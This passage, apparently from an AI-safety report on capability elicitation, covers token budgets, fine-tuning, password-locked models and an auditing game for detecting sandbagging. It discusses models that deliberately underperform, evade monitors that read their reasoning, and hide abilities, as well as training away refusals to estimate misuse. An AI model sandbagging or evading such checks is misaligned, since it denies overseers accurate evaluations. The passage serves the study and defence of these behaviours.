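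Before OpenAI trained GPT-4 to follow instructions, the model solved 5 per cent of the tasks in the basic scaffold. The June 2023 release solved 30 per cent in the same scaffold, a gain of 26 points when calculated before rounding. METR's best agent gained about as much when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo. METR then added better prompts and tools, and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at every step. This second model was trained on 8,947 human ratings. The score rose to 38 per cent, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant because each figure had a margin of error of 6 points.

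METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it well, although it still expected substantial room for improvement. The 26 points may overstate the effect of OpenAI's training, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. The 8 points are a poor guide to current models, because METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, while newer agents keep improving well beyond that.

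Davidson and colleagues tried to express such gains in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model scores 40 per cent on a test, and a better prompt raises that to 50. If the developer would have needed five times as much training compute to reach 50 per cent with the old prompt, the compute-equivalent gain is 5. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt gave a gain of more than 26 on one language test, though less on others. Step-by-step reasoning gave a gain of more than 9 on many tests, but took about ten times as much compute to run.

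Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running their own experiments, and often could calculate only a minimum gain, by finding a larger model that the improved one had beaten. They found that most of the methods improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Epoch AI's summary of the same title and UK AISI both give the range as "5 to 20x", but 20 is not an upper limit. Evaluators also can't multiply the gains from several methods, because Davidson and colleagues did not know how large the combined gain would be. A follow-up, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to predict later gains in the same unit, but relied on a good deal of guesswork that its writers admitted was "not always well-justified".

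Computing power spent while a model is running can also make up for less training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a developer who trains a model with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute at run time to match the performance. Long, difficult tasks require a larger increase.

### Longer budgets

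A longer budget helps when a run ends before the model has finished. Extra budget used to make little difference because models soon got stuck. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the institute and the security company Irregular reported that this had changed with the models of November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and about 8 per cent of its tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens but solved by 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further point cost more than the last. An average run still cost only about $10, and the expense comes from repeating many tasks many times.

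McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, extended the comparison to other subjects. For each of five public tests, they measured how much the average score rose when they increased the budget beyond the largest that evaluators typically use. They also checked whether scores had levelled off by the time they stopped testing.

| Test | Budget in tokens | Gain in points | Still rising at the end? |
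|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | Yes, for all six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | For some models |
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | For most of the newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | For some models |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | No |

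The researchers counted a curve as "still rising" if it climbed by at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. This is a low bar, equivalent to 0.3 points for the last doubling. By this standard, all ten models they examined on AISI's hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

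Gains also depend on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that scores on the two software tests rose by about 25 per cent between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The gains in the table are much smaller because they start from the large budgets evaluators already use on those tests.

A fixed token budget affects long tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time the task would take a skilled person, so agents are most likely to run out on the longest tasks. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, defined here as the length of hacking task, measured in human working time, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. If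 a developer had set a capability threshold at 8 hours, these models would have fallen below it with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one.

AISI says that without the 2.5-million-token cap, models solved so many of its tasks that it could no longer calculate a time horizon. The cap lets evaluators compare models, but a score under it can't serve as an upper bound on what they can do.

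Some evaluators now allow far larger budgets. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a test developed with METR, models must rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code. Each attempt on the current leaderboard can use up to 10 billion tokens and seven days. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology program almost perfectly in 14 hours, a job that Epoch AI thinks would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The attempt cost $251, while many software tests stop after $1 to $10 of computing. The model may have seen some of the original programs in training, though it also rebuilt several that it showed no sign of having memorised.

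Larger budgets do not always help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), an international joint testing exercise, one model gained almost nothing from many more tokens on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, even though it regularly reached its token limit. AISI says newer models benefit more from extra computing than older ones, whereas MIRI found no consistent trend in the gain per token. MIRI did find that the largest useful budget has grown over time, so evaluators have good reason not to reuse last year's budget.

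Results can also depend on how the budget is measured. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly when every model had the same small budget in dollars, because its tokens cost more, but it could achieve the best results with a large enough budget. METR also recommends telling an agent its budget, since an agent with a day to work should plan differently from one with a week. The agents in METR's 2024 experiment did not know their budgets.

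### Recording what was tried

Two careful teams can get different scores from the same model because there are so many settings to vary. UK AISI's Science of Evaluations team wrote a checklist to make elicitation work easier to repeat and compare. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is based on that checklist. Before the main experiment, researchers establish a baseline, choose how they will analyse the results and run a small pilot. They then fix obvious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They report both the methods that worked and those that didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. UK AISI expects its norms for the more intuitive parts of the work to change with experience.

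NAAIMES builds on this checklist. It recommends that evaluators record every setting they tried or discarded, the reasoning effort, and whether safeguards were on. It also recommends reporting the number of attempts, because a reader can't interpret a pass@k score without it.

Academic papers often leave such details out. *Frontier Lag*, an audit by David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor first published in May 2026, searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education or science. It compared the best model in each paper with the best one available when the tests took place, using Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one scale. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

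Most papers did not say when they had tested the model, so the auditors had to estimate the date. Among the 746 papers that gave a test date and used a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The evidence on missing settings is more direct. For models with a reasoning mode, 21.2 per cent of full papers and 2.2 per cent of abstracts said whether it was on. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. The audit did not repeat any experiments, so it can't show how many conclusions would change with a newer model or better elicitation. But before taking a published failure as evidence that current models lack an ability, a safety evaluator should check which model the researchers used and how they ran it.

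### What a flat curve shows

A model's score can stop rising with more tokens before the model has reached its limit. On HealthBench, the curve was flat from 16,000 tokens onwards, but almost none of the runs used the full 10 million they were allowed. Nearly all of them ended because the software stopped a run once the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. A larger allowance could not help because the models had stopped producing new answers.

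Other methods did raise the HealthBench score. McFadyen and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it scored above the median for the whole study. When they divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts, the success rate rose from 50 to 78 per cent. Some of that gain comes from counting the best of ten answers, which a patient could not necessarily identify. Even so, the models could give better answers than the flat curve suggested.

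A curve may also be flat because the test stopped too soon. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found almost no gain from a larger budget for DeepSeek v4 Pro on Cybench, but the original run had a low limit, which left little room for a gain to appear. On the same tasks, most models stopped improving after about 50 tool calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash was still finding solutions after 800.

Even a score of zero needs careful interpretation. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26 per cent, since a model with that rate would fail ten times running about 5 per cent of the time. Larger samples with no successes rule out lower rates too. Brown and colleagues gave Pythia, an older family of models, 10,000 attempts at each of a set of programming problems and saw no successes. Another thousand attempts would probably fail too, but the result doesn't show what the same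 models would do with worked examples or a different scaffold.

Flat curves are stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when several unrelated methods all fail, with budgets at least as large as a likely attacker's. But every method described here depends on the model responding to its input, and an ability that no prompt brings out may still appear after a little further training.

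## Training a model to show what it can do

Further training changes a model's weights, so it requires either a copy of the weights or access to a provider's fine-tuning service. Evaluators use two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to imitate good solutions. In reinforcement learning, they let the model make its own attempts and reinforce whatever led to the successful ones.

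### Copying demonstrations

A demonstration is a task with a worked solution, such as a chess position followed by the move a grandmaster chose. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the tokens in the demonstrations become more probable. The model's error, or loss, on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. If the model assigns the grandmaster's move a probability of 1 per cent, the loss is 4.6, and at 50 per cent it is 0.7.

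Suppose a model can predict the grandmaster's move but deliberately plays a worse one. Learning chess from scratch would take many changes to the weights, but learning to stop playing badly on purpose might take few, and it would lower the loss immediately. In an essay for Redwood Research, Clymer therefore expects training to remove sandbagging with few examples, as it does with refusals, because "do not sandbag" is about as simple a rule as "do not refuse".

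Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* states that evaluators can expect training on demonstrations to bring a model's performance up to the level of the demonstrations or the level at which the model can imitate them, whichever is lower.

Redwood illustrates the guarantee with chess, though the ratings here are invented. Evaluators fine-tune a model on many games by grandmasters rated 2,600. If the model then plays at 2,000, the demonstrations can't be what limits it, so it probably couldn't play at grandmaster level before the training either. If it plays at 2,600, the evaluators know only that it can play at least that well. It may have been able to play at 3,000 all along without showing it, because it was trained to copy the grandmasters, and a model that copied them faithfully would stop playing its own stronger moves.

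A safety evaluator mostly needs the first of these conclusions. If the capability threshold is at grandmaster level, the evaluator needs grandmaster demonstrations, and a model that still falls short after training on them is probably below the threshold. Demonstrations from club players can't support that conclusion, however many there are. Models sometimes outperform the demonstrations they copy, but Redwood thinks relying on this would be dangerous with a model that is secretly working against its developers.

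Even the first conclusion is justified only if copying people is a good way for the model to do the task. A model might fail to learn hacking from recordings of human experts but still hack successfully if it broke the task into different steps or wrote out far more reasoning than a person would.

### Two conditions for removing underperformance

Clymer breaks the case for fine-tuning into two conditions. First, a model that underperforms on the test must also underperform on the training tasks. Second, training must remove that underperformance, which requires that underperforming raise the loss or lower the reward and that the training be effective enough to change the behaviour.

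The first condition is easiest to meet when evaluators draw the training and test tasks at random from one large pool. With a small pool, it can fail by chance. In Clymer's example, a developer splits ten dangerous tasks evenly between the two sets. One is collusion, in which the model secretly cooperates with another model. If the model sandbags only on collusion, there is a 50 per cent chance that this task is in the test set, so the model is not trained on it. If it sandbags on three of the ten, the chance that all three are in the test set is only about 8 per cent.

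Evaluators sometimes deliberately make the training and test tasks different, because training on tasks too close to the test could teach the model the answers. But the more the tasks differ, the easier it is for a model to perform well in training and hold back in the test. The model can also distinguish the two by who wrote the text, since it continues a person's solutions in training and its own in the test. A model that can recognise its own writing could copy people faithfully in training and go back to underperforming in the test. Clymer passes on a suggestion from the researcher Fabien Roger to splice human passages into the model's solutions at irregular points, so that the model can't predict who will have written the next word.

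The second condition can fail when underperformance is rare. Suppose a model sandbags on one training task in 1,000, and its loss on that task is 5 when it could be 1. Correcting this would lower the average loss by only 0.004, so training may not remove the behaviour. That is a serious problem if a dangerous score on any single task would change the release decision.

Training on human demonstrations can also fail because people can't demonstrate the best method. Evaluators can make up for some lack of skill with time, for instance by spending a week on a solution that an agent would produce in five minutes. But they can't demonstrate a method they haven't thought of. A model trained on much of the internet might identify the owner of an anonymous account from the writing style, which a human tester in a hurry would be unlikely to manage. There are also many ways to hide a message in ordinary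 text, and a model may be good at one that no human would guess.

Clymer's remaining worry is about abilities that did not come directly from training. For example, practising learning over a few days might enable a future model to keep learning for a month while it works. Training on month-long runs might not work reliably, so evaluators would have no good way to make the model show this ability.

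### Models with a hidden ability

Demonstrations are expensive, so it matters how many an evaluator needs. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, using models whose abilities they had hidden themselves. They trained each model to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Because they knew each model's score with the password, they could measure how much of it fine-tuning recovered without the password.

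The main experiments used models with about 7 billion weights on four kinds of task: writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining what is wrong with a program, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many school and university subjects. The researchers took the demonstrations from one set of problems and measured the results on another.

On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred, perhaps because the letter of a correct answer contains less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. With good demonstrations, the models came close to the scores they got with the password on every task except explaining faults. That gap closed when the researchers used answers from the strong version of the model as demonstrations, which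 suggests that the original explanations had caused it.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their scores with the password, no matter how many answers they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues apply this finding to Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. A low score after such training is weaker evidence of inability than it looks, because the earlier model's demonstrations may have limited the score.

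Training a model on demonstrations from one part of a subject usually unlocked the rest. In mathematics, this largely held even when each area had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. Training on an area that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the others. This fits Clymer's first condition, since there is nothing to correct when the model isn't underperforming in training.

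The locks may have been unusually easy to open. To test this, the researchers built some very small models that had the lock from the start of training. These took two to four times as much data to unlock, which was still not much. But in the larger models, the researchers had first trained the ability and then added a simple rule for when to show it. An ability that is hidden naturally may be harder to bring out. When the researchers used the weak model's own answers as demonstrations, which contained nothing better to copy, scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so almost any training apparently loosens some of these locks.

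### Comparing training with other methods

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, steering (altering the model's internal activity while it runs) and fine-tuning as ways to draw out models' hidden abilities. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning methods generally worked best.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues at Dartmouth College (2026) later reused those models in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. They added a method based on attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between words. They gave four models the same 400 MMLU questions twice, once with an instruction to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They recorded the output of every head, linked the pairs whose outputs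 rose and fell together most strongly, and sorted the heads into groups with many links among their members. When the models were sandbagging, heads had fewer links within their own group. This was true for all four models under each of four ways of forming the groups.

The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. This recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did on average, and it lowered performance by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models were answering honestly. The researchers also trained only those heads on the demonstrations used for ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of MMLU questions each sandbagging model answered correctly. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

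| Model | No elicitation | Five examples in the prompt | LoRA fine-tuning | Training selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3 | 15.6 | 64.9 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 73.0 | 57.1 | 70.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3 | 51.3 | 60.1 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5 | 20.0 | 74.5 | 76.8 |

Worked examples in the prompt beat both kinds of training on Qwen but made Mistral worse, so an evaluator who tries only one method can badly misjudge a model. Results also varied between runs of the same method. Over five runs on Qwen, fine-tuning all the weights averaged 64 per cent, plus or minus 19 points, while results from training the selected heads varied by about 1 point. An evaluator looking for an upper bound should repeat the training several times and give the most weight to the best run.

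On the models from *The Elicitation Game*, the ranking of elicitation methods depended on how the ability had been hidden. For a password-locked Mistral model, five examples in the prompt gave 58 per cent, LoRA 39 and full fine-tuning 28. For a version of that model that hides the ability by disrupting its internal activity, five examples gave 27 per cent and full fine-tuning 58. The general finding that fine-tuning works better therefore doesn't always hold, at least when demonstrations are few.

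The researchers chose which heads to train by comparing a model's honest and sandbagging behaviour. In the main experiments, they could instruct the model to behave either way. But an evaluator who suspects that a model is sandbagging without having been instructed to may not know any prompt that makes it answer honestly, and so would have no honest behaviour to use in the comparison.

### When evaluators can only check the result

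Evaluators can sometimes easily check whether a model has done a task that none of them can do themselves. For example, they may not know how to break into a test computer, but they can put a secret file on it and see whether the model returns the contents.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has proposed a hypothesis about such cases, "no sandbagging on checkable tasks", which Redwood Research recommends as an alternative perspective. It holds that if a model can do a task, and people can check whether it has done it, then existing training methods can get the model to do it. The hypothesis allows for rare exceptions and excludes wildly superhuman models. A weaker version covers only tasks that people can already do themselves.

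The main argument for the hypothesis is that the model already has the knowledge, so training only has to bring it out, with a reliable check of success as the signal. The main objection is that the check doesn't help until the model succeeds at least once. If the model never breaks into the computer, and the evaluators can't show it how, training has no success to reinforce. In the weaker version, the evaluators can use demonstrations instead.

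Reinforcement learning shows how this problem arises. The simplest form, expert iteration, has the model make many attempts, keeps the best, fine-tunes the model on them and repeats. Many developers use a more refined method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for training a mathematics model. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt receives a reward, for instance 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training software then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

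advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the tokens in an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about +2.65, and each failure gets (0 − 0.125)/0.33, or about −0.38. Training therefore pushes the model much more strongly towards the success than away from any one failure.

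If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. The chance of this is p^8 + (1 − p)^8, where p is the model's success rate. It is 43 per cent for a model that succeeds one time in ten and 92 per cent for one that succeeds one time in 100. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to the success rates recorded for 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44 per cent of groups of eight would give no signal.

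Trainers can keep sampling attempts at a task until they have both a success and a failure. *DAPO* (2025) generates extra attempts and discards the groups in which every reward is the same. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the expected number of attempts needed for one task as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the success rate. This is about 10 attempts for a success rate of 10 per cent, 100 for 1 per cent and 1,000 for 0.1 per cent, and no number is enough if the model never succeeds.

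Greenblatt and colleagues ran 50 rounds of expert iteration on their password-locked models, with 640 attempts in each round, and trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faults, provided the weak model's answers were good enough to start from. It worked much less well in mathematics, where the weak model was very poor. Models locked to produce random text did not recover, because they never produced an answer worth rewarding.

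Evaluators can get the first successes in several ways. Even mediocre demonstrations help. Greenblatt and colleagues often reached high scores in fewer steps when they used some before reinforcement learning. Trainers can also start with easier tasks and move to harder ones. Clymer suggests naming a promising strategy, telling the model to try it, and checking whether it does. In 2026, Jang and colleagues built models with suppressed abilities that reinforcement learning failed to recover, but supervised training on worked solutions recovered them quickly.

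Unlike demonstrations, reinforcement learning can strengthen an approach that no human would have thought of, as long as the model happens to try it, so its results aren't limited to the level of the human experts. Evaluators who have the resources for both training methods have good reason to use both.

Carlsmith's hypothesis is therefore most plausible for tasks that people can demonstrate or on which the model sometimes succeeds. The rare exceptions are a bigger problem for evaluators than for someone who wants useful work from a model. A user can see whether the model has done the work and, if it hasn't, look for help elsewhere, but an evaluator has to work out whether each failure is one of the exceptions.

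### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how the company trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. OpenAI simulated this attacker using its own best reinforcement learning methods.

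The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general abilities. For biology, they trained it to answer specialist questions using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they gave it a command line and 264 hacking exercises, and reserved a set of professional-level exercises for the test.

The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The trained model still beat OpenAI's o3 on only one of the company's own biology tests, by one point, and scored lower on the rest. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold. The training made little difference in cybersecurity. The gain on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error, and no model solved any of the simulated networks without hints. Supervised fine-tuning and two ways of choosing among several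 attempts added at most four percentage points. These findings contributed to the decision to publish the model.

The study gives much better evidence about misuse of the weights than a test of the released model would, since the released model scored zero on one biology test because it refused. The study's upper bound is still uncertain. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and their scaffolds simple, and that further training on large amounts of text might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning could not.

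The cybersecurity result is less reassuring than the amount of training suggests. The model often wasted time on slow commands, misjudged how long its tools would run, or gave up and guessed. By METR's criteria, several of these failures look spurious, and a better scaffold might correct them. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised by the small gain, because the model already had extensive general training as an agent. The comparison with o3 also depends on how well OpenAI had elicited o3's abilities.

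### Revealing a skill or teaching one

When a score rises after training, the training may have taught the model something it could not do before. Wallace and colleagues thought their biology gains came partly from removing refusals and partly from new ability. If evaluators want to know what an attacker could do with the weights, a skill that takes only modest training to teach counts as much as an existing one, because the attacker can do the same training. But if they want to know what the model can already do, for instance to find out whether it is hiding something, newly taught skills will make it look more dangerous than it is. Redwood Research warns that the countermeasures for reluctant models could have this effect.

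The line is hard to draw even for prompts. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself supply the capability. On this definition, it is reasonable to ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but not to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt.

For training, one clue is how much the model had to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure this. They add up the model's loss on each training example just before it trains on that example. From this total, they subtract the loss the finished model would have on the same number of new examples. The result, the excess description length, is the amount of useful information the model took from the training data:

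EDL = (sum of losses during training) − n × (final test loss)

Here n is the number of examples. With logarithms to base 2, the answer is in bits.

Suppose two models start out guessing on multiple-choice questions with four options, for a loss of 2 bits per question. After training on 100 examples, both have a test loss of 0.2 bits. The first model's loss drops to 0.2 after a single example, so its training losses add up to 2 + 99 × 0.2, or 21.8 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.2 leaves an EDL of 1.8 bits. The second model improves steadily over all 100 examples, with an average loss of 1.1 bits, so its losses add up to about 110 bits and its EDL is about 90 bits. Both models end with the same test loss, but the first probably already had the knowledge to answer the questions and needed only an example of what the evaluators wanted.

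Donoway and colleagues explain why one example can be enough. A model could reasonably respond to "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". An example of the expected answer shows it which kind of response to give, and it can then apply the arithmetic it already knows to other sums. If eight interpretations of a task are equally likely and one example rules out seven, that example removes log₂ 8, or 3 bits, of uncertainty about which interpretation is intended.

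Experiments so far support the distinction. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, applied the measure to several families of models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. Revealing an existing skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In controlled experiments, the pattern depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

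A related approach limits how much of the model the training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half the improvement from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent. Current models have billions of weights, so such a small change seems more likely to direct a model towards what it knows than to teach it a subject. The paper offers this only as a possible way to distinguish drawing out existing knowledge from teaching something new.

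These measures can mislead an evaluator. Early training often teaches the model the expected format, such as starting with "The answer is", and the quick improvement can look like a hidden skill emerging. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer. A low EDL can also mean that the model learned something new that rarely comes up. If a new rule lowers the loss by 1 bit on 1 per cent of the test questions, the average loss falls by only 0.01 bits, even if those questions are about a dangerous procedure. An evaluator therefore has to look at the rare, high-risk questions separately before concluding that the training taught the model little.

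## Telling deliberate underperformance from inability

If a model's score rises after training, the first score was too low, but the rise doesn't show why. The model may have been sandbagging, or it may have been trying and needed an example of what the evaluators wanted. An evaluator who needs only an accurate score doesn't have to know which, because removing sandbagging only requires raising the score to what the model can achieve, and raising an honest model's score too does no harm. Detecting sandbagging also requires the evaluator to avoid flagging models that were trying, since otherwise a test that flagged every model would count as perfect.

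Detection is still necessary even if developers can remove sandbagging. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that a sandbagging model may be deceptive in other ways, which a corrected score would not reveal. Developers also need a way to check whether removal has worked.

### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes a contest that tested how well evaluators can detect sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, hacking, graduate-level science and noughts and crosses.

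Two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task and Oak only on the hacking exercises. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were honest. Some of the models had harmless oddities, such as frequent double negatives, so the blue team couldn't assume that a model that behaved oddly was a sandbagger. Each sandbagger had to score at least 10 points higher with its password on at least one test, and no honest model could score more than 5 points below the model it was made from. The blue team could compare all five with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model it knew to be honest.

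In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on up to 16 demonstrations from a stronger model. To win, it had to assign each sandbagger at least a 90 per cent probability of sandbagging, assign each honest model no more than 50 per cent, and support its accusations with evidence a referee could follow. The table shows the probability it assigned to each model.

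| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagger | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagger | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the blue team was right about one of the five models, Oak. It accused all three honest models and declared only Cedar fit to deploy. After the second phase, it was right about Cedar and Maple but had changed its mind about Oak, so it finished with two of five correct. The percentages probably exaggerate the team's confidence, because the rules required at least 90 per cent for a successful accusation.

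The blue team's most revealing mistake was about Yew, a copy of the honest reference model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. The team expected a bigger model to do better, so it mistook Yew's ordinary weakness for sandbagging.

The blue team had done better in an earlier practice game, with 40 person-hours and five simpler models. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, was moderately suspicious of the other and accused no honest model. So a method that works on simple models may fail when someone is trying to defeat it.

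### Training on one demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned models on a single correct solution from a test, then reran the test. Cedar's scores rose so much on so many tests that the team correctly identified it as a sandbagger. The team ran out of time before training any model on the hacking exercises. When the researchers did this with Oak after the game, its score rose by 35 points. One demonstration therefore restored full performance in both sandbaggers on the tests where they had held back.

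Some honest models improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the blue team kept accusing it of deliberate underperformance. The reference model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning tasks. At noughts and crosses, most models' scores rose to nearly 100 per cent, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the moves in the demonstration.

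The size of the gain is also a poor guide to how much a model is sandbagging. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so an evaluator who attributed the whole 35-point gain to sandbagging would have overestimated it nearly threefold.

The demonstration also has to come from the right test. Training Cedar on one science question raised its hacking score by 17 points. Oak, which held back only on hacking, gained 7 points on some reasoning tasks after training on one of them, but its hacking score didn't rise. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't raise either sandbagger's score.

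Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use training to remove any potential sandbagging instead of waiting for reliable detectors. This is harder for open-ended work such as research, where nobody can write a reference answer. Outside testers often aren't allowed to train the model at all.

The study used only ten models across both games and a single blue team, too few to estimate how often any method would succeed. Both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B. The red team also trained the underperformance in directly. A model that began to sandbag on its own might have to reason about when to do it, which would give evaluators more evidence to find. It might also resist training that easily unlocks a password-locked model. Taylor and colleagues doubt that their sandbaggers firmly conceived of themselves as holding back. If the models did not,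 the game may have put methods that look for signs of intent at a disadvantage.

### Reading transcripts and trying prompts

An evaluator who reads transcripts looks for mistakes that a capable model would not make by accident, or for reasoning about whether to do well. In the practice game, this exposed a model that made obviously intentional errors. In the main game, the blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, because its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model.

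The blue team also found reasons to suspect honest models. An AI agent that helped with the analysis noticed that Baobab had scored 49.9 per cent on the science questions and suggested that the model was aiming for 50 per cent to avoid attention. The blue team also found it suspicious that Yew repeated commands that had already failed, although weak models often do this.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to tell from inability on hard tasks, since an honest model also gets many of them wrong. In *White box control at UK AISI update on sandbagging*, Bloom and Taylor told small models to sandbag and had other models read their reasoning. These monitors seemed less reliable on harder tasks. Written reasoning can also be false. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites an experiment in which, 16 to 36 per cent of the time,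 models sandbagged without alerting a monitor that read their reasoning.

The blue team's other main method in the first phase was to change the prompt and look for unexpected gains in score. It tried worked examples and 16 other prompts, some of which, such as Bible verses, should not have helped an honest model. But such prompts often raised honest models' scores as much as the sandbaggers', or more. Honest models also differed in which prompts helped them, so comparing them with the reference model was misleading. Oak's 8-point gain on the hacking exercises was a real warning sign, but the team had no principled way to distinguish it from the false alarms.

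### Probes of internal activity

As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model is being deceptive. Researchers train it on cases where they know the answer, for example by telling the model to play an honest or a dishonest character and recording its activations in each role.

Probes were arguably the blue team's best method in the first phase. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tests, but the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on those scores, and it had reasons for doubt. Baobab's double negatives set off its probe. Maple's scores looked high only because the team compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the effect disappeared with a larger set. Oak's probe failed a basic check because its scores did not rise when the team told Oak to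 sandbag.

A probe trained on one kind of lie may miss another. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested this with 13 models they had trained to hide something, including models that did badly at maths in English but normally in other languages. They kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed it knew what it was hiding. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 50 per cent. A standard type of probe scored 85 per cent when models lied on instruction and 52 per cent on the 13 trained models. A new type, which used the activations from the model's answer to "did you lie?", fell from 81 to 65 per cent.

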